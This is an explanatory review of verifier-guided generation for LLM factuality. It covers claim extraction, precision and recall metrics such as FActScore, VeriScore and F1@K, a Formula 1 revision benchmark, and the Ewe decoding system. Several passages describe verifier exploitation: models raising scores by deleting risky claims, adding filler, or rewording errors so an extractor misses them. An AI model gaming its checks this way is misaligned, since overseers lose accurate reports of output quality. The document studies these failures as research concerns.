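# Verifier-guided generation for faithfulness and coverage without reference answers

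## How claims are checked, and what precision and recall measure

Verifier-guided generation is a group of methods that check a language model's factual statements and use the results to make its text more accurate and more complete. A program called a verifier compares each statement with evidence, such as a table of data, a document or web search results. The outcome of these checks can change the next sentence, guide a revision, lead to the removal of a doubtful statement, or serve as a reward in further training.

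The methods start from single statements because long answers are hard to grade as a whole. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted on average between 26 and 41 separate pieces of information in machine-written biographies of roughly 110 to 155 words. Two fifths of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces, so one verdict on the whole text is of little use. For most questions, nobody has written a reference answer to compare against. It is still possible to check what a text states, but checking what it leaves out is much harder, and most of the difficulties in this subject come from omissions.

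### One paragraph through the pipeline

Take an invented answer to a question about an invented bridge:

> The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931. Edith Marlow, a railway engineer, designed it, and it carried trams until 1948. It is the loveliest bridge in the county. She later drew up plans for a second crossing.

The program first extracts claims. A claim is a single factual statement that a verifier can check by itself, and this paragraph contains five: the year of opening, Marlow's profession, her role as designer, the end of the trams, and the plans for a second crossing. The sentence about loveliness contains none, because no evidence could settle it. A language model usually extracts the claims, guided by written instructions and a few examples.

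Each claim then has to be rewritten to make sense on its own, a step called decontextualization. "It carried trams until 1948" becomes "The Harrow Bridge carried trams until 1948", and "she" becomes "Edith Marlow". This step causes more trouble than one would expect.

The next step is to find evidence for each claim. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), a widely used checking program, sends each claim to Google as a search query and keeps up to ten results. Other systems look in Wikipedia or in a document that the user supplied. For the bridge example, suppose the evidence is one page from a county archive. It gives 1931 as the year of opening, names Marlow, a railway engineer, as the designer, dates the last tram to 1952, and contains nothing about a second crossing.

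The verifier labels three of the five claims as supported, the tram date as contradicted, and the second crossing as not checkable against this page. The supported share is 3/5, or 0.6, and the contradicted share is 1/5, or 0.2.

How a metric treats uncheckable claims can strongly affect its scores. When Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims against search results, the annotators found 55% supported, under 3% contradicted, and the remaining 42% or so inconclusive. Direct contradictions were so rare that VeriScore merges them with the inconclusive cases into one category, "unsupported". The claim about Marlow's second crossing would then lower the answer's score as much as the wrong tram date, so a low score may reflect limited evidence as much as false statements.

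These checks measure agreement with the evidence, which can differ from the truth. If the archivist mistyped the date and the last tram really ran in 1948, the answer would be correct but unfaithful to the page, while an answer that copied "1952" would be faithful but wrong. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. Repeating that name is faithful to the passage, while the newer name may be correct but has no support there. Min and colleagues define their measure relative to a chosen source, so it depends only on whether that source supports each claim. Faithfulness to the source is most of what one wants in a summary of a doctor's conversation with a patient. For an open question about the world, the evidence is a substitute for the truth, so the score is only as reliable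 as the evidence.

### Precision, recall, F1 and F1@K

Write T for the number of claims in a text and S for the number that the verifier finds supported. Precision, often called faithfulness, is the supported share:

precision = S / T

Recall, or coverage, needs something more, namely a list of the facts that the text ought to state:

recall = (facts on the list that the text states correctly) / (all facts on the list)

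*LongRecall* (2025) sets out the general form of the coverage test, in which a fact counts as covered when one or more statements in the text imply it. Precision is calculated over the claims in the text and recall over the facts on the list, and a true claim may not match any listed fact.

F1 joins the two in a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. The ordinary average of 1.0 and 0.1 is 0.55, but their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.18, so perfect accuracy cannot make up for poor coverage.

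When no list exists, a common shortcut is to assume that a complete answer should contain a fixed number K of supported claims. Estimated recall is then the smaller of S/K and 1, where S is the number of supported claims in the answer, also called the detail level. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and estimated recall, or zero if no claim is supported.

Suppose ten facts about the Harrow Bridge matter to the reader, each correct and relevant claim states one of them, and K is also ten.

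| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe, correct claim | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Ten claims, eight correct and relevant | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Twenty claims, ten correct and covering the whole list | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Ten true claims about other bridges | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The top row shows that precision alone is a poor target because it rewards abstention, which means refusing the question or leaving out a claim. F1@K has the advantage of needing no list, but the bottom row shows that it therefore gives full credit to filler claims, which are true and supported but do not address the question.

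Real answers can also have high precision and low recall, like the top row. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a model's reply to the question of why English is not the official language of the United States. The reply correctly stated that the country had no official language under federal law, but gave no reason. Its precision was 100% and its recall was 33.72%.

### Four metrics in three years

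Later metrics followed the approach of FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. It checked biographies against Wikipedia and reported only precision, averaged over the prompts that a model answered. When human annotators checked the facts, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-assisted PerplexityAI 71.5%. ChatGPT had declined about one prompt in seven, and its average excluded those refusals. Min and colleagues left recall to future work and advised others to report the abstention rate and the number of facts alongside the score.

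Wei and colleagues published SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) in 2024. They replaced Wikipedia with Google Search, added steps to rewrite vague claims and discard irrelevant ones, and introduced F1@K.

VeriScore followed the same year. Song and colleagues objected that both earlier metrics extract everything in a text, including opinions, advice and comparisons that no search could confirm, and then penalise the model for them. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, and it gives the extractor the neighbouring sentences so no separate rewriting step is needed. Annotators preferred its claim lists to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. It keeps F1@K and sets K for each type of task to the median number of claims across all the models' answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model, but sets K to the median number of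 *supported* claims, which is a lower threshold.

Liu and colleagues then returned to measuring recall against lists of facts. Their VeriFact method repairs claims that lost part of their meaning during extraction. Their benchmark, FactRBench, supplies reference facts for 1,096 prompts, so recall can be calculated as the share of each prompt's reference facts that a response covers.

### Where the list of facts comes from

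A reference answer is an exemplary text, usually written by a person, against which an evaluator compares an output. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, calls a metric reference-free when it compares the output with the data that the model received and never with a reference answer. Some tasks cannot have a reference answer. *Pitwall* (2026), which describes a system for briefings during live motor races, notes that nobody has written a correct commentary on a race still in progress. In medicine, reference answers exist, but Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, point out that public collections of expert-written notes are small and that scores based on wording shared with a reference track clinical accuracy poorly.

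Measuring precision requires only evidence to check claims against, but measuring recall also requires a denominator, the total number of relevant facts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that nobody can easily find every relevant fact for an open question. Researchers have used five substitutes for this total, and recall means something different under each.

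A structured record allows the strictest check. If software can derive every checkable fact from a database, as Santillana does with Formula 1 timing data, the list of facts is complete and recall can be counted exactly. Few subjects have such a record, and the list is complete only for the types of fact that the software's rules cover.

The next best basis for measuring recall is the source document. Jhaveri and colleagues have GPT-4o extract claims from the transcript of a medical consultation and measure how many of them the written note implies. This suits a summary, because nothing outside the conversation can count as missing. Open questions have no single source, so Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, retrieve documents and extract facts from them. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and again for importance to the topic, and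 a weighted recall gives more credit for facts with high ratings. Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall, but their unweighted figures don't show this consistently. On one set of general prompts, all six models had precision between 20% and 33% and recall below 9%. On another set, LongFact, three of the six had higher recall than precision. The list of facts also depends on which documents the search engine tends to return.

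A third way is to pool claims from several models. For 649 of the FactRBench prompts, Liu and colleagues collected answers from four strong models and kept every claim that passed verification, about 71 facts per answer. For the other 447 prompts, from the discussion site Reddit, they extracted the facts from popular human replies, so that half of the benchmark is reference-free only in a loose sense. GPT-4o reached a recall of 77.1% on the model-pooled lists and 16.5% on the human ones. Part of this gap arises because GPT-4o had contributed facts to the pool, as Liu and colleagues warn, but Mistral-7B, which had contributed none, also fell from 52.0% to 12.8%. The questions differ between the two halves as well, so the lists don't explain the whole drop. Still, Mistral-7B's precision fell only from 77.8% to 70.7%, so it seems likely that most of the drop in recall comes from measuring models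 against what people chose to mention.

The fixed count K is the easiest substitute to use and the crudest. Liu and colleagues object that it takes no account of the question. With K at 20, a perfect answer to a question with five relevant facts gets a recall of 0.25, while an answer that covers a third of sixty relevant facts gets 1.0. Jafari and colleagues add that how models happen to behave doesn't show how much a good answer should contain. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five training methods, and the choice of K and the choice of evidence source each changed scores more than any of the methods did.

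The fifth substitute is the model's own verified knowledge. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sample eight answers to each question from a model before training, extract the claims, and check them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, after duplicates and trivia are removed, form a checklist. Recall is the share of this checklist that a later answer states consistently, so contradicted and missing items both lower it. The aim is for the model to express reliably what it can already produce. The checklist leaves out any fact that appeared in none of the eight samples, so an answer can have full recall and still omit what the reader most needed. For this reason, Li and colleagues use the checklist for training and outside evidence for their final evaluation.

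### How extraction errors pass into the score

Precision and recall both take the extracted claims as given. If the extractor misses the tram sentence in the bridge example, precision rises from 3/5 to 3/4 with no change to the text. If it misses the year of opening instead, precision drops to 2/4, and recall also drops if the metric matches the extracted claims against the list. *Pitwall* therefore treats the extractor's coverage as a condition for a meaningful score, because the verifier cannot refute a claim the extractor missed.

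A subtler error is to drop context that a claim depends on. Liu and colleagues had four annotators review 451 claims that SAFE's extractor had drawn from models' answers. About 13% were incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. In one answer, the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more *if demand for gold jewellery disappeared*, but the extracted claim left out the condition. In a further set of claims, people repaired the incomplete ones by hand and the verifier checked them again. The label changed for 24.9% of the repaired claims. Far fewer were now supported and more were contradicted, so the faulty extraction had made the models look more accurate than they were.

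Missing context can also make a claim fail when it should pass. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, imagine a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", it may be rejected because of evidence that he opposes regulation of something else. They propose restoring all the missing context, checking the claim again, and counting the omission as a fault if the verdict changes.

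Adding context to every claim does not solve the problem, because it can change the proposition being checked. In an example from *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024), the fragment "He was a director" becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", which combines several facts. *DnDScore* also compares combinations of methods for splitting text into claims, adding context and checking, using one fixed set of biographies written by twelve models. The average score ranged from 33.0% to 61.5% across these combinations. With FActScore's checking step unchanged, the score still ranged from 33.0% to 47.7% depending on how the claims were prepared. These differences are larger than many of the improvements that papers in this field report.

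Repetition also distorts the count. SAFE's extractor turned one phrase about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place", and each counts separately towards precision and K. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) judged 39 of the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from a single answer to be faulty. On their benchmark of 400 annotated answers, human extraction and labelling gave a score of 0.792 on a variant of F1@K. Four existing pipelines all gave scores that were too high, including 0.899 from VeriScore and 0.960 from SAFE. Wan and colleagues' own program gave 0.780, close to the human score, but they also built the benchmark.

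A system that improves its score under one extractor and one verifier may have learned to write sentences that this pair scores favorably. The obvious test is to score its output with a second verifier that uses a different extractor and preferably different evidence.

### Where a verifier can act

Huang's review of 116 works sorts methods by what they change while a trained model is answering a request. If training is also included, a verifier can be used at four points. During decoding, while the model is still producing words, the system can pause to check what it has written and correct an error before later sentences build on it. During revision, the system uses the verifier's labels as editing instructions for a complete draft. During selection, the system keeps the best-scoring of several drafts or cuts the claims that fail, which raises precision and may lower recall. During training,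 the verifier's score serves as a reward that changes the model itself, which can then write without a verifier.

The training cases rely on reinforcement learning. A model produces outputs, a reward function gives each a number, and training makes outputs with high numbers more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy. Older methods such as PPO also train a second network to predict how much reward to expect, so that they can tell a good result from an ordinary one. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without it, which saves memory, as the textbook treatment in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *OR Else* (2026) traces the method to the DeepSeekMath paper and its use at larger scale to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

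advantage of an answer = its reward − mean reward of the group

If four answers have F1 scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the advantages (each score minus the mean) are −0.3, 0, 0 and +0.3. Training makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely. Jhaveri and colleagues subtract only the mean, using three medical notes per conversation; Li and colleagues also divide by the spread of the rewards in the group. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, corrects a bias that can favour longer answers, which matters when the reward is calculated by counting claims.

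GRPO reinforces an answer in the same way whether it outscores its group by being more accurate and complete or by dropping every risky claim, adding filler, or using phrasing that the verifier wrongly accepts. Raising the score in ways that do not improve the text, or that harm it, is called verifier exploitation.

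## Revising from a complete list of facts: Formula 1 strategy explanations

Formula 1 is one of the few subjects where a program can list in advance the facts that an explanation should contain. The sport publishes timing data for every car on every lap, and a program can use a few fixed rules to turn that data into a record of who stopped when, on which tyres and with what result. In June 2026, Santillana used such records to build a benchmark that measures recall exactly and a method that revises a draft until it matches the record. Santillana provides plenty of evidence for the benchmark but very little for the method.

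Formula 1 drivers stop in the pit lane to change tyres, and the laps between two stops are called a stint. Tyres come in harder and softer mixtures called compounds. In an undercut, a driver stuck behind a rival stops first, gains time on fresh tyres, and is ahead once the rival has stopped too. In an overcut, the driver stays out longer than the rival and tries to gain time before stopping.

### From timing data to a list of facts

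Santillana's program downloads the data with FastF1, an open-source library, and uses rules to derive events from it. It treats each change of stint as a pit stop. It keeps an undercut or overcut only if the two cars were close together on the track, so that the order of their stops explains who gained, rather than a general difference in speed. It records a defence when a driver stays ahead of a faster car that is within 1.5 seconds for at least five consecutive laps. This rule correctly identifies Fernando Alonso's eleven laps in front of Lewis Hamilton in Hungary in 2021.

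The result is 7,253 instances: 2,444 defences, 2,034 undercuts, 1,500 tyre strategies, 1,125 overcuts and 150 race summaries. Each combines the relevant data, a question in English, Spanish or Portuguese, and a list of the facts an answer should state. For a tyre strategy, the list contains the number of stops, the lap of each stop, the changes of compound and the finishing position. For an undercut or overcut, it contains both drivers' pit laps, the type of move, whether it worked and how much time it gained.

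The list is complete only for these kinds of facts, which someone had to choose. For example, the rules put the finishing position in every explanation of a tyre strategy, but a race engineer explaining why a driver stopped on lap 20 might reasonably leave it out.

The paper assigns 6,004 instances from 2018–2024 to training and says the remaining 1,249, used for testing, come from 2026, but elsewhere it gives the test season as 2025. 2025 is more likely, because *Pitwall*, Santillana's follow-up paper of July 2026, lists 24 races for 2025 and only five for 2026. Five races could hardly supply 1,249 instances when the whole collection averages fewer than fifty per race. In either case, the test races are not in the training data.

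### Eight types of claim and two extractors

The verifier checks typed claims rather than sentences. An extractor first reduces the text to these claims, which are small records such as "driver X, pit lap, 12", and a program looks each one up in the data. The eight claim types are pit lap, compound change, number of stops, compound used in a stint, final position, undercut or overcut, outcome of that move, and time gained.

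Santillana built two extractors. One uses regular expressions, which are search patterns for particular wordings, and works mainly in English. The other, used in the main comparison, is a language model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family that handles all three languages.

The lookup itself seems sound. A template that prints only true statements had a precision of 1.000 on 207 instances, and a version with deliberate errors had 0.593. However, the template's sentences are predictable, and claims are harder to extract from free prose. On 120 mixed explanations, the automatic score correlated moderately (0.55) with the verdicts of a judge model, gpt-5.5. The judge comes from the same family as the extractor, and no human judges took part.

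Swapping the extractor is a better test of how stable the scores are. When DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted the claims, the systems ranked in the same order, and the scores of individual answers correlated with the originals at 0.82. Scores from the regular expressions correlated at only 0.50. For four of the five models scored this way, precision was eight to eleven points lower with the regular expressions than with the language model. These gaps matter for the revision loop because its result was measured with the regular expressions.

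### The loop, with one instance worked through

A language model writes an explanation, and the verifier checks it. The program then sends the model instructions to fix contradicted claims and add facts on the list that the text has not covered. The model rewrites the text, and the cycle repeats for a few rounds.

Take an invented driver, Renn, who starts on medium tyres, changes to hard ones on lap 15, returns to mediums on lap 38 and finishes fourth. The list has six facts: the number of stops, two pit laps, two compound changes and the finishing position. Suppose the first draft is this:

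> Renn stopped twice, on laps 15 and 36, and finished fourth, which kept the team's title hopes alive.

The extractor finds four claims. The number of stops, the first pit lap and the finishing position are correct, and lap 36 is wrong, so precision is 3/4, recall is 3/6 and F1 is 0.6. The program tells the model to correct the second pit lap to 38 and to add the two compound changes. The model then writes:

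> Renn stopped twice, changing from medium to hard tyres on lap 15 and back to mediums on lap 38. He finished fourth, which kept the team's title hopes alive.

All six facts are now in the text, and precision and recall are both 1.0. If the model had only deleted "and 36", precision would also have reached 1.0, but recall would have stayed at 0.5. The remark about title hopes is unchanged because none of the eight types covers it.

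The instruction to add facts depends on having the complete list. Revision against retrieved evidence has no such list, so it needs another method for detecting omissions.

### How the ranking changes when coverage counts

Santillana tested how much six general-purpose models omit without guidance, using a sample of 207 instances limited to tyre strategies, undercuts and overcuts. The English and Portuguese results differ the most.

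| Model | English precision | English recall | English F1 | Portuguese precision | Portuguese recall | Portuguese F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
| gpt-5.5 | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
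| gemini-2.5-pro | 0.824 | 0.469 | 0.598 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.820 | 0.420 | 0.555 | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |

The paper's headline result is that grok-4.3 has the highest precision in Portuguese but covers only 0.46 of the facts and comes last by F1. In English, the same model comes first by F1. It made 8.9 claims per answer in English and 4.3 in Portuguese, so its caution in Portuguese doesn't extend to English. The Portuguese margins are also so small that a slightly different sample could have reversed them. Grok-4.3 leads gpt-5.5 in precision by 0.001 and trails gemini-2.5-pro in F1 by 0.009.

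The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 support Santillana's argument better. In both Spanish and Portuguese, it has the lowest precision of the six models but the highest F1, by a wide margin in Portuguese. Choosing a model by precision alone would have ruled out the one with the most coverage.

In the English columns, the scores for grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 cover only about two thirds of the questions that the other models answered, because the hosting platform's content filter rejected 71 of the 207 questions for these two.

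Santillana describes low recall as abstention, but abstention doesn't seem to be the only cause. In English, gpt-5.5 made 5.9 claims per answer and covered 53% of the list, while small models that Santillana trained for the task made 5.6 claims and covered 97%. Many of gpt-5.5's claims seem to have been repetitions or points that the list leaves out. Recall here measures partly how informative an answer is and partly whether the model includes what the author of the rules considered worth mentioning.

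The typical fault was different in race summaries, which cover the whole race. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote long summaries, but their precision was 0.49 and their recall 0.42, because much of the narrative could not be confirmed from the data.

Santillana repeated the comparison with weather forecasts from NOAA, the US weather agency. Each record gives the temperature, wind, chance of precipitation and state of the sky, and five of the models wrote forecasts from 150 records in each language. Grok-4.3 had the highest precision in all three languages but never ranked first or last by F1. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest precision in all three, but the highest F1 in English and Spanish. In Portuguese, its F1 was also the lowest. The effect is weaker than in racing, as one would expect when there are so few facts to leave out. The weather results extend the finding to another subject but do not independently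 confirm it, because the author and the scoring method are the same.

### Asking for every fact

The models may have left facts out because they weren't asked to include them. The standard prompt calls for an explanation based only on the data and doesn't mention length. Santillana therefore used a second prompt to ask five of the models for every supportable fact, and named the kinds: pit laps, compounds, stops, the move and its outcome, time gained and positions.

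Mean recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two of the five models improved. Gemini-2.5-pro rose from 0.47 to 0.56, while DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped from 0.76 to 0.57. Precision rose for four models and stayed level for the fifth, although Santillana describes a loss of precision.

It is strange that asking for more facts produced fewer, and it is hard to conclude much from this without reading the answers. Truncation is one possible cause. Santillana mentions that a reasoning model needed a larger output limit because its internal reasoning had cut the answer short. The experiment shows that this prompt failed, but one prompt is not enough to support Santillana's conclusion that prompting does not explain the low coverage.

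Other work also suggests that instructions alone are not enough. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* describes a test in which models receive the claims before writing. Even then, over 70% of leading models' outputs included something inconsistent with those claims. Further training raised the F1 of an 8-billion-parameter model from 69.1% to 91.0%.

### Small models that learned the template

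Training had an even larger effect in the Formula 1 case. Santillana fine-tuned four small open models (1 to 7 billion parameters) using LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. Qwen2.5-3B's F1 score rose from 0.737 to 0.982 in English, and the other three models also reached about 0.98. All four scored higher than every untuned frontier model.

The training texts explain most of this. They came from templates that print the key facts, and the same rules produced both the templates' contents and the fact list. The small models learned which facts count and how to phrase them so that the extractor would find them. Santillana acknowledges the problem and says the real test is text outside the templates.

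*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) shows how badly a shared source can distort a comparison. It tested LEX Chat, which searches a body of court decisions, against a list of valid citations extracted from those same decisions. With a sparse list, LEX Chat beat every independent system. With a fuller list, its lead over the weakest one shrank to 0.011, and it stood out mainly because it abstained from citing on 21 of 100 queries. The racing list has no comparable gaps within its eight types, but the tuned models have the same kind of advantage over models never exposed to a template.

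*Pitwall* gives some idea of what happens when the training text doesn't follow templates. Santillana trained two versions of Qwen2.5-3B to write live race briefings, one on template text and the other on richer commentary, mostly by GPT-4o, that had passed the verifier. The template version made no contradicted claims, but it wrote only 28 to 52 tokens (word fragments) at a time and added little to the template. The richer version wrote vivid, accurate text when the data covered six cars, but when the data gave only the leader and the age of his tyres, it invented pursuing drivers and the gaps between them.

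Every training text was faithful to its own data, so false examples did not cause the invented facts. Santillana attributes them to the model having learned a style that needs more facts than sparse data can supply. Two of three other base models failed in the same way, and the third, Phi-4-mini, used vague phrases that made no checkable claim. The audit was small and qualitative, but it suggests that the near-perfect scores are specific to a narrow way of writing and may not hold when a model has to write more freely.

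### Whether the loop adds facts

The abstract of the June paper states that verifier-guided generation improves both precision and recall. The only evidence is that the precision of gpt-5.4-mini in English rose from 0.640 to 0.881. The loop is designed to improve both measures, but the current (second) version of the paper gives no recall figure for it, and nobody has shown a joint improvement.

Deletion alone could explain the rise in precision. In the first drafts, 64 of every 100 claims were supported. If the model had removed about 27 of the 36 unsupported claims and added nothing, precision would have risen to roughly 0.88 and recall would not have changed.

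The loop's baseline precision of 0.640 is also puzzling. It comes from the regular expressions, but in the comparison of extractors the same model has a precision of 0.742 with the regular expressions and 0.819 with the language model. The loop's drafts may have come from a different or harder sample. Measured from 0.742, the gain would be 14 points instead of 24.

In a public discussion of the paper on Hugging Face, a reader asked whether guidance adds relevant facts or merely favours claims that the model can defend. Santillana agreed that in open subjects the method could drift towards "defendable abstention", and said that the difference can only be measured against a complete list. That is right, but it makes the missing recall figure harder to excuse, because a complete list was available for the Formula 1 explanations.

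If recall did rise, the gain would show that the model can follow an editing instruction, because the loop tells the model which listed facts are missing and the benchmark then counts how many listed facts the text contains. Santillana stresses that the method uses no reference text, which is true, but the list of missing facts partly substitutes for one because it specifies what a good answer contains. The model has had the underlying data from the start, so the list adds no new information, but it does tell the model which facts to select, which the untuned models were bad at doing themselves. A fair comparison would give the model the same list in its first prompt and test whether the rounds of checking add anything.

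The other weakness is that the same verifier guided and scored the revisions, so an error would count as corrected if rewording it made the extractor miss it. This could easily happen, since the pattern-based extractor in *Pitwall* found only zero to two claims in texts that made four to fifteen. That extractor looks for different types of claims, so the June paper's extractor may not miss claims at the same rate, but both use fixed patterns to read free prose.

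An audit of a medical system shows that such a loop can introduce errors and miss them. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), between 85% and 95% of correction loops ended with the verifier no longer refuting any claim. The researchers then examined 160 cases in detail. Of 59 real errors, 38 were corrected and eight more ended with a narrower claim. In 15 other cases, the verifier wrongly refuted a correct claim and the rewrite turned it into an error that the loop's final check would pass.

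The best outside evidence on fixing errors and adding missing facts comes from Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*. They trained a verifier to compare a text with a small set of structured facts, label each fact correct, incorrect or omitted, and flag extra content in the text. A second model then revised the output for up to three rounds. They scored the results with measures other than their own verifier, a check that the Formula 1 loop lacks.

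The gains in written text were slight. Llama 3.1 8B revised descriptions of facts from the WebNLG collection, and three rounds with the verifier raised the score from 65.60 to 65.71 on PARENT, a measure that gives credit for covering the source data. The first drafts were already strong, so there was little to fix. When the same model criticised and revised its own text without a verifier, the score fell to 62.65, so the verifier at least kept revision from making the text worse.

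Results were much better in the opposite direction, where a system reads a text and lists the facts in it. On one collection, three rounds raised the F1 score from 40.89% to 50.79%, compared with 41.96% for self-criticism. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues point out that each piece of feedback in this task corresponds to adding, removing or changing one entry, whereas a text needs free rewriting. The loop therefore seems to work, and much of the difficulty seems to lie in turning a list of corrections into good prose. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues also warn that a mistaken label from the verifier does more harm than a mistaken score, because it leads to a needless edit.

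### Claims that the schema leaves out

More rounds of revision cannot fix an error that the extractor never records. Santillana reports a case in which a model had to explain how a driver held off a rival for two laps. The data included both drivers' names, but mentioned the teammate protected by the defence without naming him. The model named the teammate as Verstappen and credited him with a swing in the title fight. Neither detail was in the data, but the answer still got a perfect score. No claim type covers the identity of a protected teammate or the effect on a championship, so the extractor skipped both statements.

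The paper also prints a briefing by gpt-5.4-mini that seems to contain another error the verifier missed. The briefing says that Verstappen's overcut on George Russell failed because Russell had stopped first, but gives lap 12 for Verstappen's stop and lap 13 for Russell's. The verifier found six of the eight claims supported, including both laps, and one contradicted, the claim that the overcut had failed. It did not mark the false statement about who stopped first as contradicted, because the schema has no type for the order of stops.

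The record may also contain an error. A driver who stops a lap before a rival is attempting an undercut, yet the briefing describes an overcut, and the verifier's data mark the move as successful. The briefing mentions a first cycle of stops, so two parts of the race may have been mixed up. If not, the rules misclassified the move, and the loop would instruct a model to add a false fact.

The revision loop doesn't check statements outside the schema. The program flags a wrong pit lap until the model corrects it, but it doesn't flag an invented motive, so the motive stays in the final text among accurate details. *Pitwall* expands the schema to ten types, adding ones such as pace, gaps and safety cars, but it still has no type for causes or motives.

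Efimov-Zhang and colleagues avoid a fixed schema by having their verifier report anything in the text that isn't in the data. This was its hardest task. On artificial errors in WebNLG, the verifier they used for revision identified omitted and incorrect facts with an F1 of about 97%, but extra content with only 79%. The verifier can copy an omitted fact from the data, but it has to find an added statement in the text and work out what it means. People also struggle to identify additions. Human annotators marking them in a set of restaurant descriptions had an agreement score of 0.104, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

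## Checking claims while the text is being written: the Ewe system

Ewe, short for Explicit Working Memory, checks sentences while the model is still writing, whereas the Formula 1 loop revises a finished draft. If any claim in a sentence fails, Ewe deletes the sentence and rewrites it. Ewe answers open questions, for which no complete record exists, so it gets its evidence from web searches. Chen, Li and colleagues at Meta (2024) introduced the system in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* and published a revised version of the paper at ACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference. Ewe had the highest F1@K in every comparison they ran, but much of its lead over an unaided model comes from ordinary retrieval.

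### One sentence through the loop

Before the model starts its answer, a search program retrieves passages related to the question and places them in the memory. In the paper's example, the model then writes that the bird of paradise plant prefers a dry atmosphere.

Generation pauses at the end of the sentence. VeriScore's extraction model lists the claims, here only one, and the program sends that claim to Google as a query. VeriScore's verification model then compares the claim with the returned snippets. One snippet gives the preferred humidity of Strelitzia, the plant's botanical name, as a tropical 60–70%, so the claim fails and the snippet goes into the memory. A separate search uses the question and the new sentence to find background passages in Wikipedia and C4, a large collection of web pages. Ewe then backtracks, which means it deletes the sentence and lets the model write it again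 from the same point with the new evidence in memory.

Ewe removes a whole sentence if one claim in it is unsupported, and the rewrite may not restore the sentence's correct claims. Because VeriScore counts unconfirmed claims as unsupported, Ewe will also delete true sentences about obscure matters, perhaps often. In one of the paper's tests, VeriScore rated about a third of the unaided model's claims as unsupported. When Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) later had people check answers from six leading models, only about 10% of the claims on existing prompt sets were false. The models differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large. On a new set of harder prompts, the people found about 40% of claims false, which would give a system like Ewe much more to correct.

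### Memory units and checking intervals

The usual way to give a model evidence is to paste the passages in front of the question as one long text. Ewe instead divides its memory into units of a fixed number of tokens. For each unit, it stores the keys and values, the numbers a transformer model calculates from a text and uses to choose each later word. Because Ewe processes the units separately, it can replace one without reprocessing the others or the answer written so far.

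At each layer of the network, the model combines every unit with the question and the text so far, and calculates one result per unit. It calculates one more result from the question and text alone, which Chen and colleagues found made long answers more fluent. With k units, the combined result is

h = (α₁h₁ + … + αₖ₊₁hₖ₊₁) / (α₁ + … + αₖ₊₁)

where hᵢ is one of the separate results and αᵢ is the total attention behind it before normalisation. If three results have totals of 6, 3 and 1, they contribute 60%, 30% and 10%. A passage that bears on the next word therefore has more influence than one that doesn't.

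The memory follows a first-in, first-out rule, so a new passage replaces the oldest one even if that one is still useful. Chen and colleagues also tried discarding the least relevant passages first, but this worked no better. In a test on 50 prompts, using many memory units lowered precision and left recall about the same, probably because outdated passages stayed in memory too long. Shorter units raised precision and lowered recall, while longer ones did the opposite.

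In the main experiments, Ewe was set to retrieve at every generation step and check claims every 8 steps. A step is presumably one token, since the paper caps answers at 1,024 steps. Ewe skips a scheduled retrieval or check if the model hasn't finished a new sentence, so in practice both happen about once per sentence. Checking less often made the results worse. The first version of the paper reported that frequent checking did not always help, because Ewe rewrites a sentence only once and the second attempt is not always better. The revised paper drops that finding but keeps the single rewrite.

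### Gains over the base model and over retrieval

Chen and colleagues tested Ewe with the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on four sets of prompts: 250 from LongFact, 141 from Fava, 241 from AlpacaFact and 181 requests for biographies. Every prompt asked for as many specific details as possible. They scored the responses with VeriScore's F1@K, with K between 31 and 55 depending on the prompt set.

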